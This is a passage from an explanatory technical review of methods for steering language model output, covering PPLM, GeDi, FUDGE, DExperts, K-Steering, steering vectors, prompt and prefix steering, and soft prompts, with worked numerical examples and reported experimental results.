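Raising this total also makes related words more likely. In a sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first word from the list, which was "laws". This probably happens because words on the same topic have similar output vectors, so a hidden state that raises the probability of one also raises that of the others.

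Sentiment is harder to define by a list of words, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier on film reviews. This single-layer classifier has about a thousand parameters per attribute and takes as input the average of GPT-2's final-layer vectors over the text. The classifier has to score the text with the next token included, but gradients can't pass through sampling. PPLM therefore feeds GPT-2 an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. This average usually doesn't match the embedding of any actual token, so the gradient is approximate.

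The classifier also worked on subjects unrelated to film. Given the prompt "The chicken", the model wrote a rave about a meal under positive steering, while under negative steering it continued the prompt as "The chickenpox epidemic" and went on to describe a bad flu season.

### The experiments of 2019

The topic test used seven word lists and 20 opening phrases, with three samples for each combination. The sentiment test used 15 openings and two sentiments. Dathathri and colleagues compared plain GPT-2 with steered GPT-2, each with and without a selection step. This step generates several texts, discards repetitive ones and keeps the one that the attribute model scores highest. Nine paid annotators compared the results in pairs and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

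| Version | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Plain, with selection | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered, with selection | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Steering accounted for most of the improvement in topic control. Selecting the best of several samples helped little on its own, because plain GPT-2 seldom wrote anything on topic. For sentiment, steering alone was no better than selecting from ordinary samples, and it lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. Combining the two worked much better than either alone. Success with both methods also varied by topic, from 27% for military to 69% for politics.

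PPLM with selection scored 56% on the five topics that CTRL's codes covered, while CTRL, a model almost five times as large, scored 50%. CTRL scored higher on sentiment, 76.7% to 70%, but the gap amounts to only two texts out of 30 from each system. The pairwise method also adds some uncertainty, since the same version of PPLM scored 73.7% on sentiment when annotators compared it with the other versions in the table and 61.1% when they compared it with a method that reweights output probabilities.

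PPLM can also steer away from an attribute by following the gradient in the opposite direction. With a toxicity classifier, it cut the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts optimised in an earlier attack to provoke racist output. On ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

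### Why a high score can come with bad text

A classifier learns from the hidden states a language model produces when it processes real text. Its gradient gives the direction that raises the classifier's score, but following it can move the hidden state away from those the classifier learned from.

To see the consequence, we can add a third word to the example, with output vector (−1, 1), that makes no sense in the sentence. Its probability starts at 0.09. One step of size 3 instead of 0.5 moves the hidden state to (−1.19, 4.39), which raises the classifier's probability above 0.999 and the nonsensical word's to 0.77. That word gains the most probability because its vector is closer in direction to the classifier's weights than the other two are. The classifier measures only which way the hidden state points, not whether the next word fits.

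Image classifiers have the same weakness, and Dathathri and colleagues borrow the term "fooling examples" for text that scores well in this way. Their safeguards limit the problem, but the fluency rating of 2.79 for sentiment steering suggests they don't remove it.

The classifier can also be poor. Yang and Klein tested whether programs could finish rhyming couplets with the right metre, the right rhyme and a complete sentence. PPLM never succeeded. Its metre and rhyme classifiers were very inaccurate, and Yang and Klein suspect that GPT-2's last layer doesn't hold this information in a form that a small classifier can extract. If so, more or larger steps would not have helped.

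### The cost of repeated backward passes

With ten updates, PPLM needs at least eleven forward passes and ten backward passes through the language model for every token. The updates must run in sequence because each starts from the result of the one before. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured the slowdown on a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The plain model took 0.06 seconds per token and PPLM took 3.1, so a passage of 256 tokens took about 15 seconds without steering and 13 minutes with it. Because PPLM is so slow, later researchers often tested it on fewer prompts than its rivals.

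### Reweighting the output instead

GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts adjust the output probabilities and leave the hidden states unchanged. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token in the same test.

An ordinary classifier is slow at this because it has to read the text once for every candidate token, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands. Krause and colleagues avoid this by using a small language model trained with control codes as the classifier. They run it twice, once with the code for the desired attribute a and once with the code for its opposite, ā. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token, and Bayes' rule turns the pair into a classification. If both attributes are equally likely beforehand,

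$$p(a \mid x_{\text{up to }t}) = \frac{p_{\text{small}}(x_{\text{up to }t} \mid a)}{p_{\text{small}}(x_{\text{up to }t} \mid a) + p_{\text{small}}(x_{\text{up to }t} \mid \bar{a})}$$

GeDi raises this probability to a power greater than one to strengthen the control, then multiplies the large model's probabilities by the result. Whatever the two codes have in common cancels out. For example, a small model trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" likely under both the positive and the negative code, so the word gets no boost. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from that small model, it tended to turn any opening into a film review. But it could guide the larger GPT-2 to write cheerful or gloomy continuations of novels. Human raters found GeDi's control of sentiment slightly stronger than PPLM's.

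FUDGE multiplies the model's probabilities by a classifier's forecast about the finished text, as the first section described. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, which makes it easy to use several attributes at once:

$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{\text{before}}, a_1, \dots, a_K) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{\text{before}}) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(a_k \mid x_{\text{up to }t}) + \text{constant}$$

The sum is exact only if the attributes are independent given the text. Yang and Klein used it for the couplets, with one classifier each for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. To reduce computation, they scored only the 200 most likely tokens. FUDGE met all three conditions 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a GPT-2 they had fine-tuned for the task. On the topics from the PPLM experiments, annotators judged 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic, and fluency was nearly equal. Neither method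 used a selection step in this test.

DExperts uses no classifier at all. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, fine-tune one language model, the expert, on text with the attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with its opposite. They add the difference between the two models' logits to the logits z of the main model:

$$p_{\text{final}} = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

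This multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. In the earlier example, the main model gives "hypertension" a probability of 0.7 and "high blood pressure" 0.3. If an expert trained on patient leaflets gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and an anti-expert trained on journal articles gives them 0.8 and 0.2, then the main model's probabilities become 0.13 and 0.87 with α = 1. With α = 2, the probability of "hypertension" falls to 0.01.

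DExperts works without access to the main model's internals, and its expert and anti-expert can be much smaller than the main model. Liu and colleagues used it to steer a version of GPT-3 through a commercial interface that returned only the 100 most likely tokens. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. On GPT-2, it fell from 52.0% to 12.8% with DExperts and to 21.7% with GeDi, while PPLM left it at 51.8%. PPLM's much better result in 2019 came from prompts designed to provoke toxic text. Such text may be easier to correct than the occasional toxic continuation of a harmless prompt.

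These results weaken one argument for editing hidden states. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting hidden states works better than reweighting the output because it also promotes related words that aren't on the topic list. But they compared PPLM with a crude form of reweighting that gave the listed words a fixed boost. FUDGE also promotes related words, by boosting any token that makes a listed word more likely to appear later.

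### Nonlinear classifiers and several attributes

PPLM is slow because its classifier takes its input from the top of the language model, but the method changes hidden states at every layer below, so the gradient has to pass through the whole model. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, which trains a small neural network to recognise K attributes in the hidden states of one layer and changes the hidden states at that layer. The gradient therefore passes only through the small network, which has two hidden layers of 256 units.

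Let $g_i(h)$ be the network's logit for attribute i. The user names a set of attributes to increase, $T^+$, and a set to avoid, $T^-$, and K-Steering takes steps that lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(h) = -\operatorname*{mean}_{i \in T^+} g_i(h) + \operatorname*{mean}_{j \in T^-} g_j(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\nabla_h \mathcal{L}(h)$$

Because the network is nonlinear, it can steer different hidden states in different directions. In the worked example, the classifier was linear, so every update moved the hidden state along the same line, (−1, 2). *ODESTEER* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that following any linear classifier's logit amounts to adding a fixed steering vector. For a nonlinear example, suppose that one coordinate x of h tracks formality and the target is a moderate value of 3. The score −(x − 3)² has a gradient of +4 at x = 1 and −4 at x = 5, so following it makes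 a casual text more formal and a stiff text less formal, which no fixed vector can do.

Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on six conversational tones and ten debate styles, using three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Their main comparison averaged one fixed steering vector per attribute. For each method, they searched for the largest strength at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text coherent. They then measured how much steering raised the probability that a second classifier assigned to the requested attributes, based on the last layer's hidden states. K-Steering raised this probability more than the averaged vectors did in 14 of 15 settings. Its gains were 0.17 to 0.46 with a single tone, compared with 0.11 to 0.24 for the fixed vectors, but shrank to between 0.07 and 0.09 with three tones at once.

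The second classifier had the same design as the one that did the steering, so its scores may overstate the change in the text. Oozeer and colleagues checked this by having a language model judge the output in the 15 cases where the two methods differed most. It picked the same winner as the classifier in 10 of them, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. When they applied both methods at every layer instead of one, on six pairs of debate styles, neither was clearly better. K-Steering did less damage to general ability. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 57.3% of a small set of knowledge questions correctly both with and without it, while averaged vectors lowered this to between 52.8% and 55.5%.

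Repeating the update helped when the steps were small, but the computation grew in proportion to the number of steps. Large steps quickly made the text incoherent. The best step size varied widely with the layer, from 0.7 at layer 4 to 25 at layer 27.

To remove an attribute, K-Steering offers a shortcut that takes one gradient, v, and reflects the hidden state across the plane at right angles to it:

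$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

This beat the equivalent operation with fixed vectors on six of ten debate styles but did worse on most tones. The reflection assumes that the attribute is already present. In the worked example, it moves (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and changes the classifier's score from −1 to +1, so it would raise the attribute's probability from 0.27 to 0.73.

*ORBIT* (2026) criticises K-Steering for tying its classifier to a fixed set of attributes. Adding a seventh tone means collecting examples and retraining the classifier, though this takes far fewer resources than retraining a language model on a new control code.

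### Successors in 2026

Several methods from 2026 still use a steering direction that depends on the hidden state. In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) observe that a fixed vector can help on average but backfire on a sizeable share of inputs. They therefore learn a score for each concept, use its gradient at the current hidden state as the steering direction, and coordinate the changes across layers.

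Zhao and colleagues treat steering as moving the hidden state in many small steps, whereas adding a fixed vector is one large step in a straight line. They estimate how many times more common a hidden state is in examples of desired behaviour than in examples of undesired behaviour. They then follow the gradient of the logarithm of that ratio, recomputing the gradient at every step. They report improvements over earlier steering methods of 5.7% on a truthfulness test, 2.5% on a helpfulness test and 2.4% on a toxicity test.

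Control theory guarantees that if every step along such a path raises the score, the hidden state will reach the region where the score is positive and stay there. This guarantee applies only to the score, not the generated text, and Zhao and colleagues warn that steering by an inaccurate score can do harm.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, address the same problem as PPLM, how to keep the text close to what the original model would write. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector $u_t$ to the last hidden state at each position, just before the model computes its logits. The evaluator can be any program that gives a whole response a number, called a reward, because MISVO needs no gradient from it. In each round, MISVO generates 16 or 32 responses to the prompt and adjusts the vectors to favour the tokens in responses that scored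 above the average of the others. The adjustment requires only the model's output matrix W, with no backward pass through the layers.

The penalty in MISVO approximates the KL divergence. For one position it is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability:

$$\text{penalty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_{i \sim p}\big[(W u_t)_i\big]$$

The first update in the worked example changed the two logits by −0.37 and +0.73. The formula, which is accurate only for small changes, gives a penalty of 0.12, while the exact divergence is 0.15. Adding (1, 1) to the logits would be a longer step, but it would raise both equally and leave the probabilities unchanged, so the penalty would be zero. A penalty based on the vector's length would be larger for (1, 1) than for the first update.

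In a test on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, MISVO found responses with an average reward of 9.60 at a measured divergence of 47.5. Without the penalty, the reward was 9.31 and the divergence 162.2. Keeping the best of 256 ordinary responses gave a reward of 8.89. In this case, staying closer to the original model also led to higher rewards, as one would expect if large changes mostly produce worse text. However, the model that scored the responses also guided the search, so part of the gain may come from that model's errors.

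That doubt applies less to the programming tasks, because their reward was the share of unit tests the code passed. On the smallest model, the pass rate was 73.9% with MISVO and 70.3% when keeping the best of the same number of ordinary samples. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 73.3% with both methods.

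## What do steering vectors change, and how reliable are they?

The linear classifier in the previous section's example always pushed the hidden state along the same line, (−1, 2). A program can compute such a direction once, store it as a steering vector, and then steer without running the classifier or any backward passes. Steering then requires little more than one vector addition per token.

### Computing and adding the vector

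The simplest recipe is the difference of means. The program runs the model on texts that have the attribute and on texts that don't, records a hidden state for each text at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{with}}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{without}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The subtraction cancels what the two groups share, so the texts should differ as little as possible except in the attribute. Suppose the hidden states of two pairs of texts differ by (−1, 3) and (−1, 1). The average is v = (−1, 2), which has the same direction as the classifier's. Adding half of v (α = 0.5) to the hidden state (1, 0) gives (0.5, 1), close to the hidden state after two classifier updates. A negative α moves the text away from the attribute.

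To use the formula, the developer must choose the examples, the layer, the token positions and the strength α. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions about a behaviour. They recorded the hidden state at the answer letter, once with the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the other. They varied which letter stood for the behaviour, because otherwise v might only capture the difference between "A" and "B". They tested every layer on a separate set of questions and chose layer 13 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and layer 21 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. They added the vector only at the last token, while many other researchers add it at every token.

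Steering strength is the hardest setting to choose. The table continues the worked example with all three words from the previous section. The second word is the one we want, and the third makes no sense in the sentence.

| α | Hidden state | First word | Second word (wanted) | Third word (nonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
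| 1 | (0, 2) | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | (−2, 6) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

As steering strength increases, the wanted word at first becomes more likely, then loses to the nonsensical one. PPLM's updates shrink as its classifier becomes more certain that the text has the attribute, but a fixed vector pushes equally hard even when the attribute is already present. In practice, too much strength leads to repetition, overuse of the target word or malformed sentences. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a response as a success only if it shows the behaviour and is still readable.

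### Trained and generated vectors

A developer can also train v by gradient descent. The model stays frozen while the vector is adjusted until the steered model assigns a high probability to example responses that contain the desired concept. RePS (reference-free preference steering) uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, and trains the vector to make the steered model favour the response with the concept.

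The user still has to search for a good α for every RePS vector, which can mean generating hundreds of responses. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by training α together with v. It also lists scores for the older methods on 500 concepts from AxBench, where combined scores range from 0 to 2. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, difference-of-means vectors scored 0.32, vectors trained on example responses alone scored 0.79, and RePS scored 0.89. An instruction in the prompt scored 1.08.

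Each trained vector needs its own examples and training run. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) instead train a second network to generate the vectors. This network converts a user's written description, such as a request for C++ syntax, into a vector for the frozen model. The second network is a copy of the language model with some later layers removed, trained on about 16,000 descriptions.

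On the same Gemma model, HyperSteer scored 1.09 for descriptions from its training set and 0.93 for new ones. The second score is slightly higher than that of RePS, which needed a separate training run for every concept. Much of HyperSteer's success depends on also giving the network the model's hidden states for the user's prompt. A version that received the prompt's text but not its hidden states scored 0.84 and 0.76, and one that received only the description scored 0.75 and 0.63. The best version therefore produces a different vector for each prompt rather than a fixed steering vector.

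### How often a vector works

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs. If it raises a behaviour by two points on half the inputs and lowers it by one on the rest, the average still rises by half a point. Tan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 40 datasets, most of them about a model's persona. For each question, they varied α from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the gap between the logits of the two answers. A positive slope of this gap against α means the vector works on that question, and a negative slope means it reverses the behaviour.

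In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope. This was partly because some vectors worked better when "A" stood for the behaviour and others when "B" did, even though the training examples contained equal numbers of each. This difference explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

Vectors that worked with one prompt usually still worked when Tan and colleagues added an instruction to it. The rank correlation between the two results was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors tended to carry over less well the more the added instruction changed the model's ordinary behaviour, although this relationship was weak. This is still a concern because people mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. All these tests measured a choice between two answers, so they don't show how often a vector would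 reverse the tone of a whole paragraph.

Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These methods condense a few worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into one vector, which should let the model perform the task without seeing the examples. The table shows how often the vector recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt.

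| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The last two rows are optimistic because they use the best settings for each combination of model and task. These vectors also differ from difference-of-means vectors, so the percentages don't carry over directly to control of tone or style. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no pattern that explained the failures. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both of their models (rank correlation 0.77), but two chat models are too few to show that this agreement is general.

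### Reading the vector before the behaviour appears

Ye and colleagues found that averaging hidden states over text full of emojis is a poor way to build an emoji vector. They tested 20 targets, including refusals, nonsense answers, ordinary concepts such as cats, and styles such as flattery, on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They varied only the text and token positions from which they took the hidden states. The table gives the average share of successful responses.

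| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that a steering vector works best when it comes from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. For emoji use, that point is before the answer begins. They tested this on tasks such as giving the opposite of "big", where hidden states from just before the answer "small" steered the model far better than states averaged over text that included the answer.

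Vectors averaged over text with both the instruction and the answer still scored fairly well, at 0.426. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model partway through an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emojis, so the average includes some of the useful signal. When they removed the component along the "about to produce" direction from these vectors, success on Gemma fell from 0.521 to 0.305.

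They then improved the choice of contrasting text. To build a vector for dogs, they put an instruction and examples about dogs before an unfinished sentence such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They took the hidden state at the last word and subtracted the state for the same sentence without the earlier text about dogs. This is still a difference of means, but the two texts now have identical endings. On Gemma, average success rose from 0.601 with ordinary contrasting examples to 0.863. Each figure uses the best layers and strength found in a search, so a developer who has to fix the settings in advance should expect lower success.

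The choice of token matters even among those just before the response. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) compared four formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the reply in Llama 3.1. For vectors meant to make the model express a particular fear, one token gave a success rate of 74.5% and the other three gave 9% to 12%. For moods, that same token did worst, at 72.5%, while two others reached at least 96%.

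Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore choose, at each layer, the token that attends most to the words describing the concept. This raised average success across five kinds of concept to 78%, compared with 61% for the best single token. Many concepts that had seemed impossible to steer could be steered with a vector from a different token.

### How prompts steer

Prompts often control text better than steering vectors, so Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes the hidden states. They generated a response with an instruction to be sycophantic, then ran the model on the same response without the instruction. The difference between the two hidden states at each token is the instruction's steering effect. It was close to zero at some tokens and large at others, which tended to be at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn either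 sycophantic or neutral.

A fixed vector with a fixed α can't reproduce this pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps one direction z but calculates a separate strength for each token from its hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

The max function sets the strength to zero wherever w·h + b is negative, so many tokens can pass through unchanged. In the main version, training adjusts z, w and b to bring the steered hidden states as close as possible to the prompted ones. Training uses only responses in which the prompt succeeded.

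Heyman and Vandeputte tested three traits, "evil", sycophantic and hallucinating, and compared the methods at the strength where the text was as coherent as prompted text. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a difference-of-means vector at one layer scored 30 out of 100 for the trait. A vector trained to imitate the prompt with the same strength at every token scored 50, PSR, which varies the strength by token, scored 75, and the prompt itself scored 96. The advantage of varying the strength mostly disappeared when the methods steered every layer, with the constant-strength version scoring 91 and PSR 96. Later layers can apparently shift the effect of constant steering towards the tokens where a prompt would have acted.

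PSR was less successful with instructions about format. The larger of two Gemma 2 models followed 72% of them with the best version of PSR and 86% with a prompt. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as a request for three sections, which a single direction cannot specify. Others seem to need changes along more than one direction.

### Steering one token or a few

A prompt is given once, at the start, and still affects the end of a long response. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether a steering vector could do the same. Their method, prefix steering, adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four.

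Steering can affect the text after it stops in two ways. Later tokens draw on the altered hidden state through attention, and the first steered words become part of the text that the model continues. In one example, the prompt asked for instructions to make a dangerous drug. Steering the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate these two effects.

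A shorter intervention needs more strength. Let $a_i$ be the attention weight that a later token gives to position i. If the full method adds λv at every position in a set S, then the single-position strength that approximately matches its effect on one attention calculation is

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where j is the one position that prefix steering changes. If the steered positions together receive 60% of the attention and position j receives 10%, the single vector has to be six times as strong. In measurements on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, this value gave the closest match among the strengths tested. It isn't necessarily the best setting for behaviour, since a perfect match would also reproduce the damage that full steering does.

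Zhu and Zhu tested refusals, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting a mathematical answer, on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more of the model's accuracy on knowledge and mathematics questions, though full steering was sometimes stronger. The effect extended beyond the opening words, since the format of the final answer changed even after long reasoning. Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, while steering did better on refusals and on keeping the answer in plain text, which the models don't usually do.

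Bao and colleagues measured more directly how much steering every token hurts performance. They trained vectors for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge and applied them either throughout the prompt and response or only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The table shows the models' accuracy on arithmetic problems when they were instructed or steered to mention a concept.

| Control | Gemma 2, 9B | Qwen 2.5, 32B |
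|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| Vector at every token | 4.2% | 6.9% |

Steering every token (full steering) almost eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic. The four-token vectors also scored slightly higher on AxBench. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, however, they expressed the concept less well than full steering on the Gemma models, though not on the larger Qwen. Full steering also best resisted prompts that told the model to avoid the concept.

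Bao and colleagues say that developers can't take a vector made for steering every token and apply it to only a few, because the best directions differ. Zhu and Zhu did this with difference-of-means vectors and kept much of the control. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. A refusal or a polite tone tends to continue once the response has started that way, whereas the model has to work an unrelated bridge into an answer about something else. Zhu and Zhu also chose a new strength for each length of intervention, which requires the extra search that Bao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

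### Why steering is hard to predict

Steering may fail because the examples give a poor estimate of the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions, and when the groups with and without the attribute are well separated. In the worked example, the differences (−1, 3) and (−1, 1) point in fairly similar directions. If they had been (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), their average would have been (−1, 0), which resembles neither. However, *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that separation didn't consistently predict success.

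The experiments on token position suggest that vectors are often taken from the wrong token. The evidence is strong because Ye and colleagues, and Davarmanesh and colleagues, changed only the position, and success rose sharply. This may also explain the reversals that Tan and colleagues found in 2024, since they took their hidden states at the answer letter, after the choice had appeared. However, the newer studies report success rates for whole concepts, not individual questions. Repeating the question-by-question test with vectors from an earlier token would show whether the reversals disappear too.

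Da Silva and colleagues point instead to differences in how models work internally. Function vectors are based on the assumption that a small number of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, carry the information about a task. In one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it was built from 128 heads, and results kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. A method that selects ten heads would fail on this model however good the examples were.

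Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some unpredictability would remain even with a well-made vector. A model represents more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles, and changing one concept also changes others. For any given input, they define an axis: the difference between the hidden state when the prompt asks for the concept and the hidden state when it doesn't. A steering vector then splits into a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it:

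$$v = v_{\text{axis}} + v_{\perp}$$

The part along the axis moves the text steadily towards the concept. The perpendicular part can help or hinder, depending on its direction around the axis, and the helpful directions differ from one input to another. The hypothesis takes its name from the axis and the directions around it.

According to the hypothesis, we can't tell from the axis alone which directions will help. Suppose a two-dimensional space contains three concepts with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or from equal amounts of the first two. An observer who sees only the total can't distinguish these cases, even though the same steering vector might interact differently with each.

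Gao and colleagues tested the idea on 100 concepts, mainly with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. As they removed more of the vector's perpendicular part, the concept and the incoherent text both appeared only at higher steering strengths. This fits the prediction that the perpendicular part causes both. But removing it also shortens the vector, so weaker steering may explain part of the effect.

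They also compared pairs of inputs with similar axes. If the axis determined the helpful directions, such pairs should need similar strengths before the concept appeared. The correlation was −0.034, effectively zero. That agrees with the hypothesis that the axis does not determine these directions, but random variation in when a concept first appears could produce the same result.

The hypothesis hasn't yet led to an easy fix. Removing the perpendicular part gave the most stable text, but this requires finding the axis for each input by running the model with the concept written into the prompt. A user who can do that could often use the prompt without steering.

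## What does a soft prompt learn, and can anyone read it?

A developer makes a soft prompt by training a few vectors while the model stays frozen, then stores them for later use. The two main versions date from 2021. In prompt tuning, the trained vectors go before the token embeddings at the input, and the model processes them like any other embeddings. In prefix-tuning, they are keys and values for a few extra positions in every attention layer, and the real tokens can attend to these positions even though they don't correspond to any text.

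### Training the vectors

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, started from the observation that context can steer a model without any change to its weights. The word "Barack", for instance, makes "Obama" a likely continuation. They wanted a context that would make GPT-2 turn a table of facts into a sentence. Written instructions failed in their early tests, and searching for better wording is difficult because a word can't change by a small amount. A vector can, so gradient descent works on it. If x is the table, y the desired text and P the trained vectors, training minimises

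$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid P, x, y_{\text{before}})$$

This is the attribute-conditioning loss with P in place of the readable value, but training adjusts P instead of the model's weights. The loss does not favour vectors that correspond to words.

A five-position prefix for the medium-sized GPT-2 is less than 0.1% of the size of the model, which has 345 million parameters. Each position has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers in each of the 24 layers, so the prefix takes 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 numbers. Li and Liang found that training these numbers directly was unstable, so they used a small network to generate them during training and then discarded it.

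They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with human-written references. On restaurant descriptions, prefix-tuning scored 69.7 and fine-tuning the whole model scored 68.2. On another dataset, the advantage was larger for subjects missing from the training data, where prefix-tuning scored 45.6 and fine-tuning scored 27.7. Prefix-tuning also did better with only 50 to 500 training examples. It was slightly worse at summarising news articles, even with a prefix about 20 times as large.

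In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained only the input vectors. Five vectors for the largest T5 model contain 20,480 numbers, compared with the model's 11 billion parameters. On a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning trailed fine-tuning on the smaller T5 models but matched it on the largest, where even a single trained vector gave strong results. Li and Liang had tried training input vectors alone on GPT-2 and reached only 62.2 BLEU on the restaurant descriptions. Model size may explain the disagreement, although the tasks also differed.

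Both methods let one copy of a model serve many purposes. A server can batch requests from different users and put a different soft prompt in front of each one.

### What one prefix position does to attention

We can work out exactly what a prefix does inside one attention head. Let $s_j$ be the match between the current token's query and the key of token j, and let $v_j$ be that token's value. Without a prefix, the head's output is

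$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

Now add one prefix position with value v, and let s be the match between its key and the query. The prefix adds one term to the numerator and one to the denominator:

$$o' = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j + e^{s} v}{Z + e^{s}}$$

The prefix's share of the attention is $\lambda = e^s / (Z + e^s)$. The first sum equals Zo, and Z/(Z + e^s) equals 1 − λ, so

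$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda v$$

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) derives the same result for any number of prefix positions, where v is an average of the prefix values, weighted by how much attention each one gets.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with $e^{s_j}$ equal to 3 and 1, and their values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its output is (0.75, 0.25). We add a prefix with $e^s = 1$ and the value (−1, 2), which was the steering vector in the earlier examples. Then λ is 1/5, and the new output is

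$$0.8 \times (0.75,\ 0.25) + 0.2 \times (-1,\ 2) = (0.4,\ 0.6)$$

The prefix moves the output towards its own value, much as adding a steering vector would. The change is λ(v − o) for the prefix and αv for a steering vector.

The formula also shows how the two methods differ. A steering vector with a large α can push a hidden state as far as the user likes, whereas a prefix can move a head's output no further than v. The prefix also weakens the contribution of the text itself, by the factor 1 − λ. And its strength depends on the current token, because λ depends on the query:

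$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - \log Z)}}$$

This is a logistic function of the match s, so a prefix can act strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Heyman and Vandeputte had to add a trained strength function to steering vectors to get this effect.

However, Z grows with the length of the text. If the text in the example becomes ten times as long and its tokens match equally well, Z rises from 4 to 40 and λ falls from 0.2 to 0.024. A fixed steering vector added at every token doesn't weaken this way.

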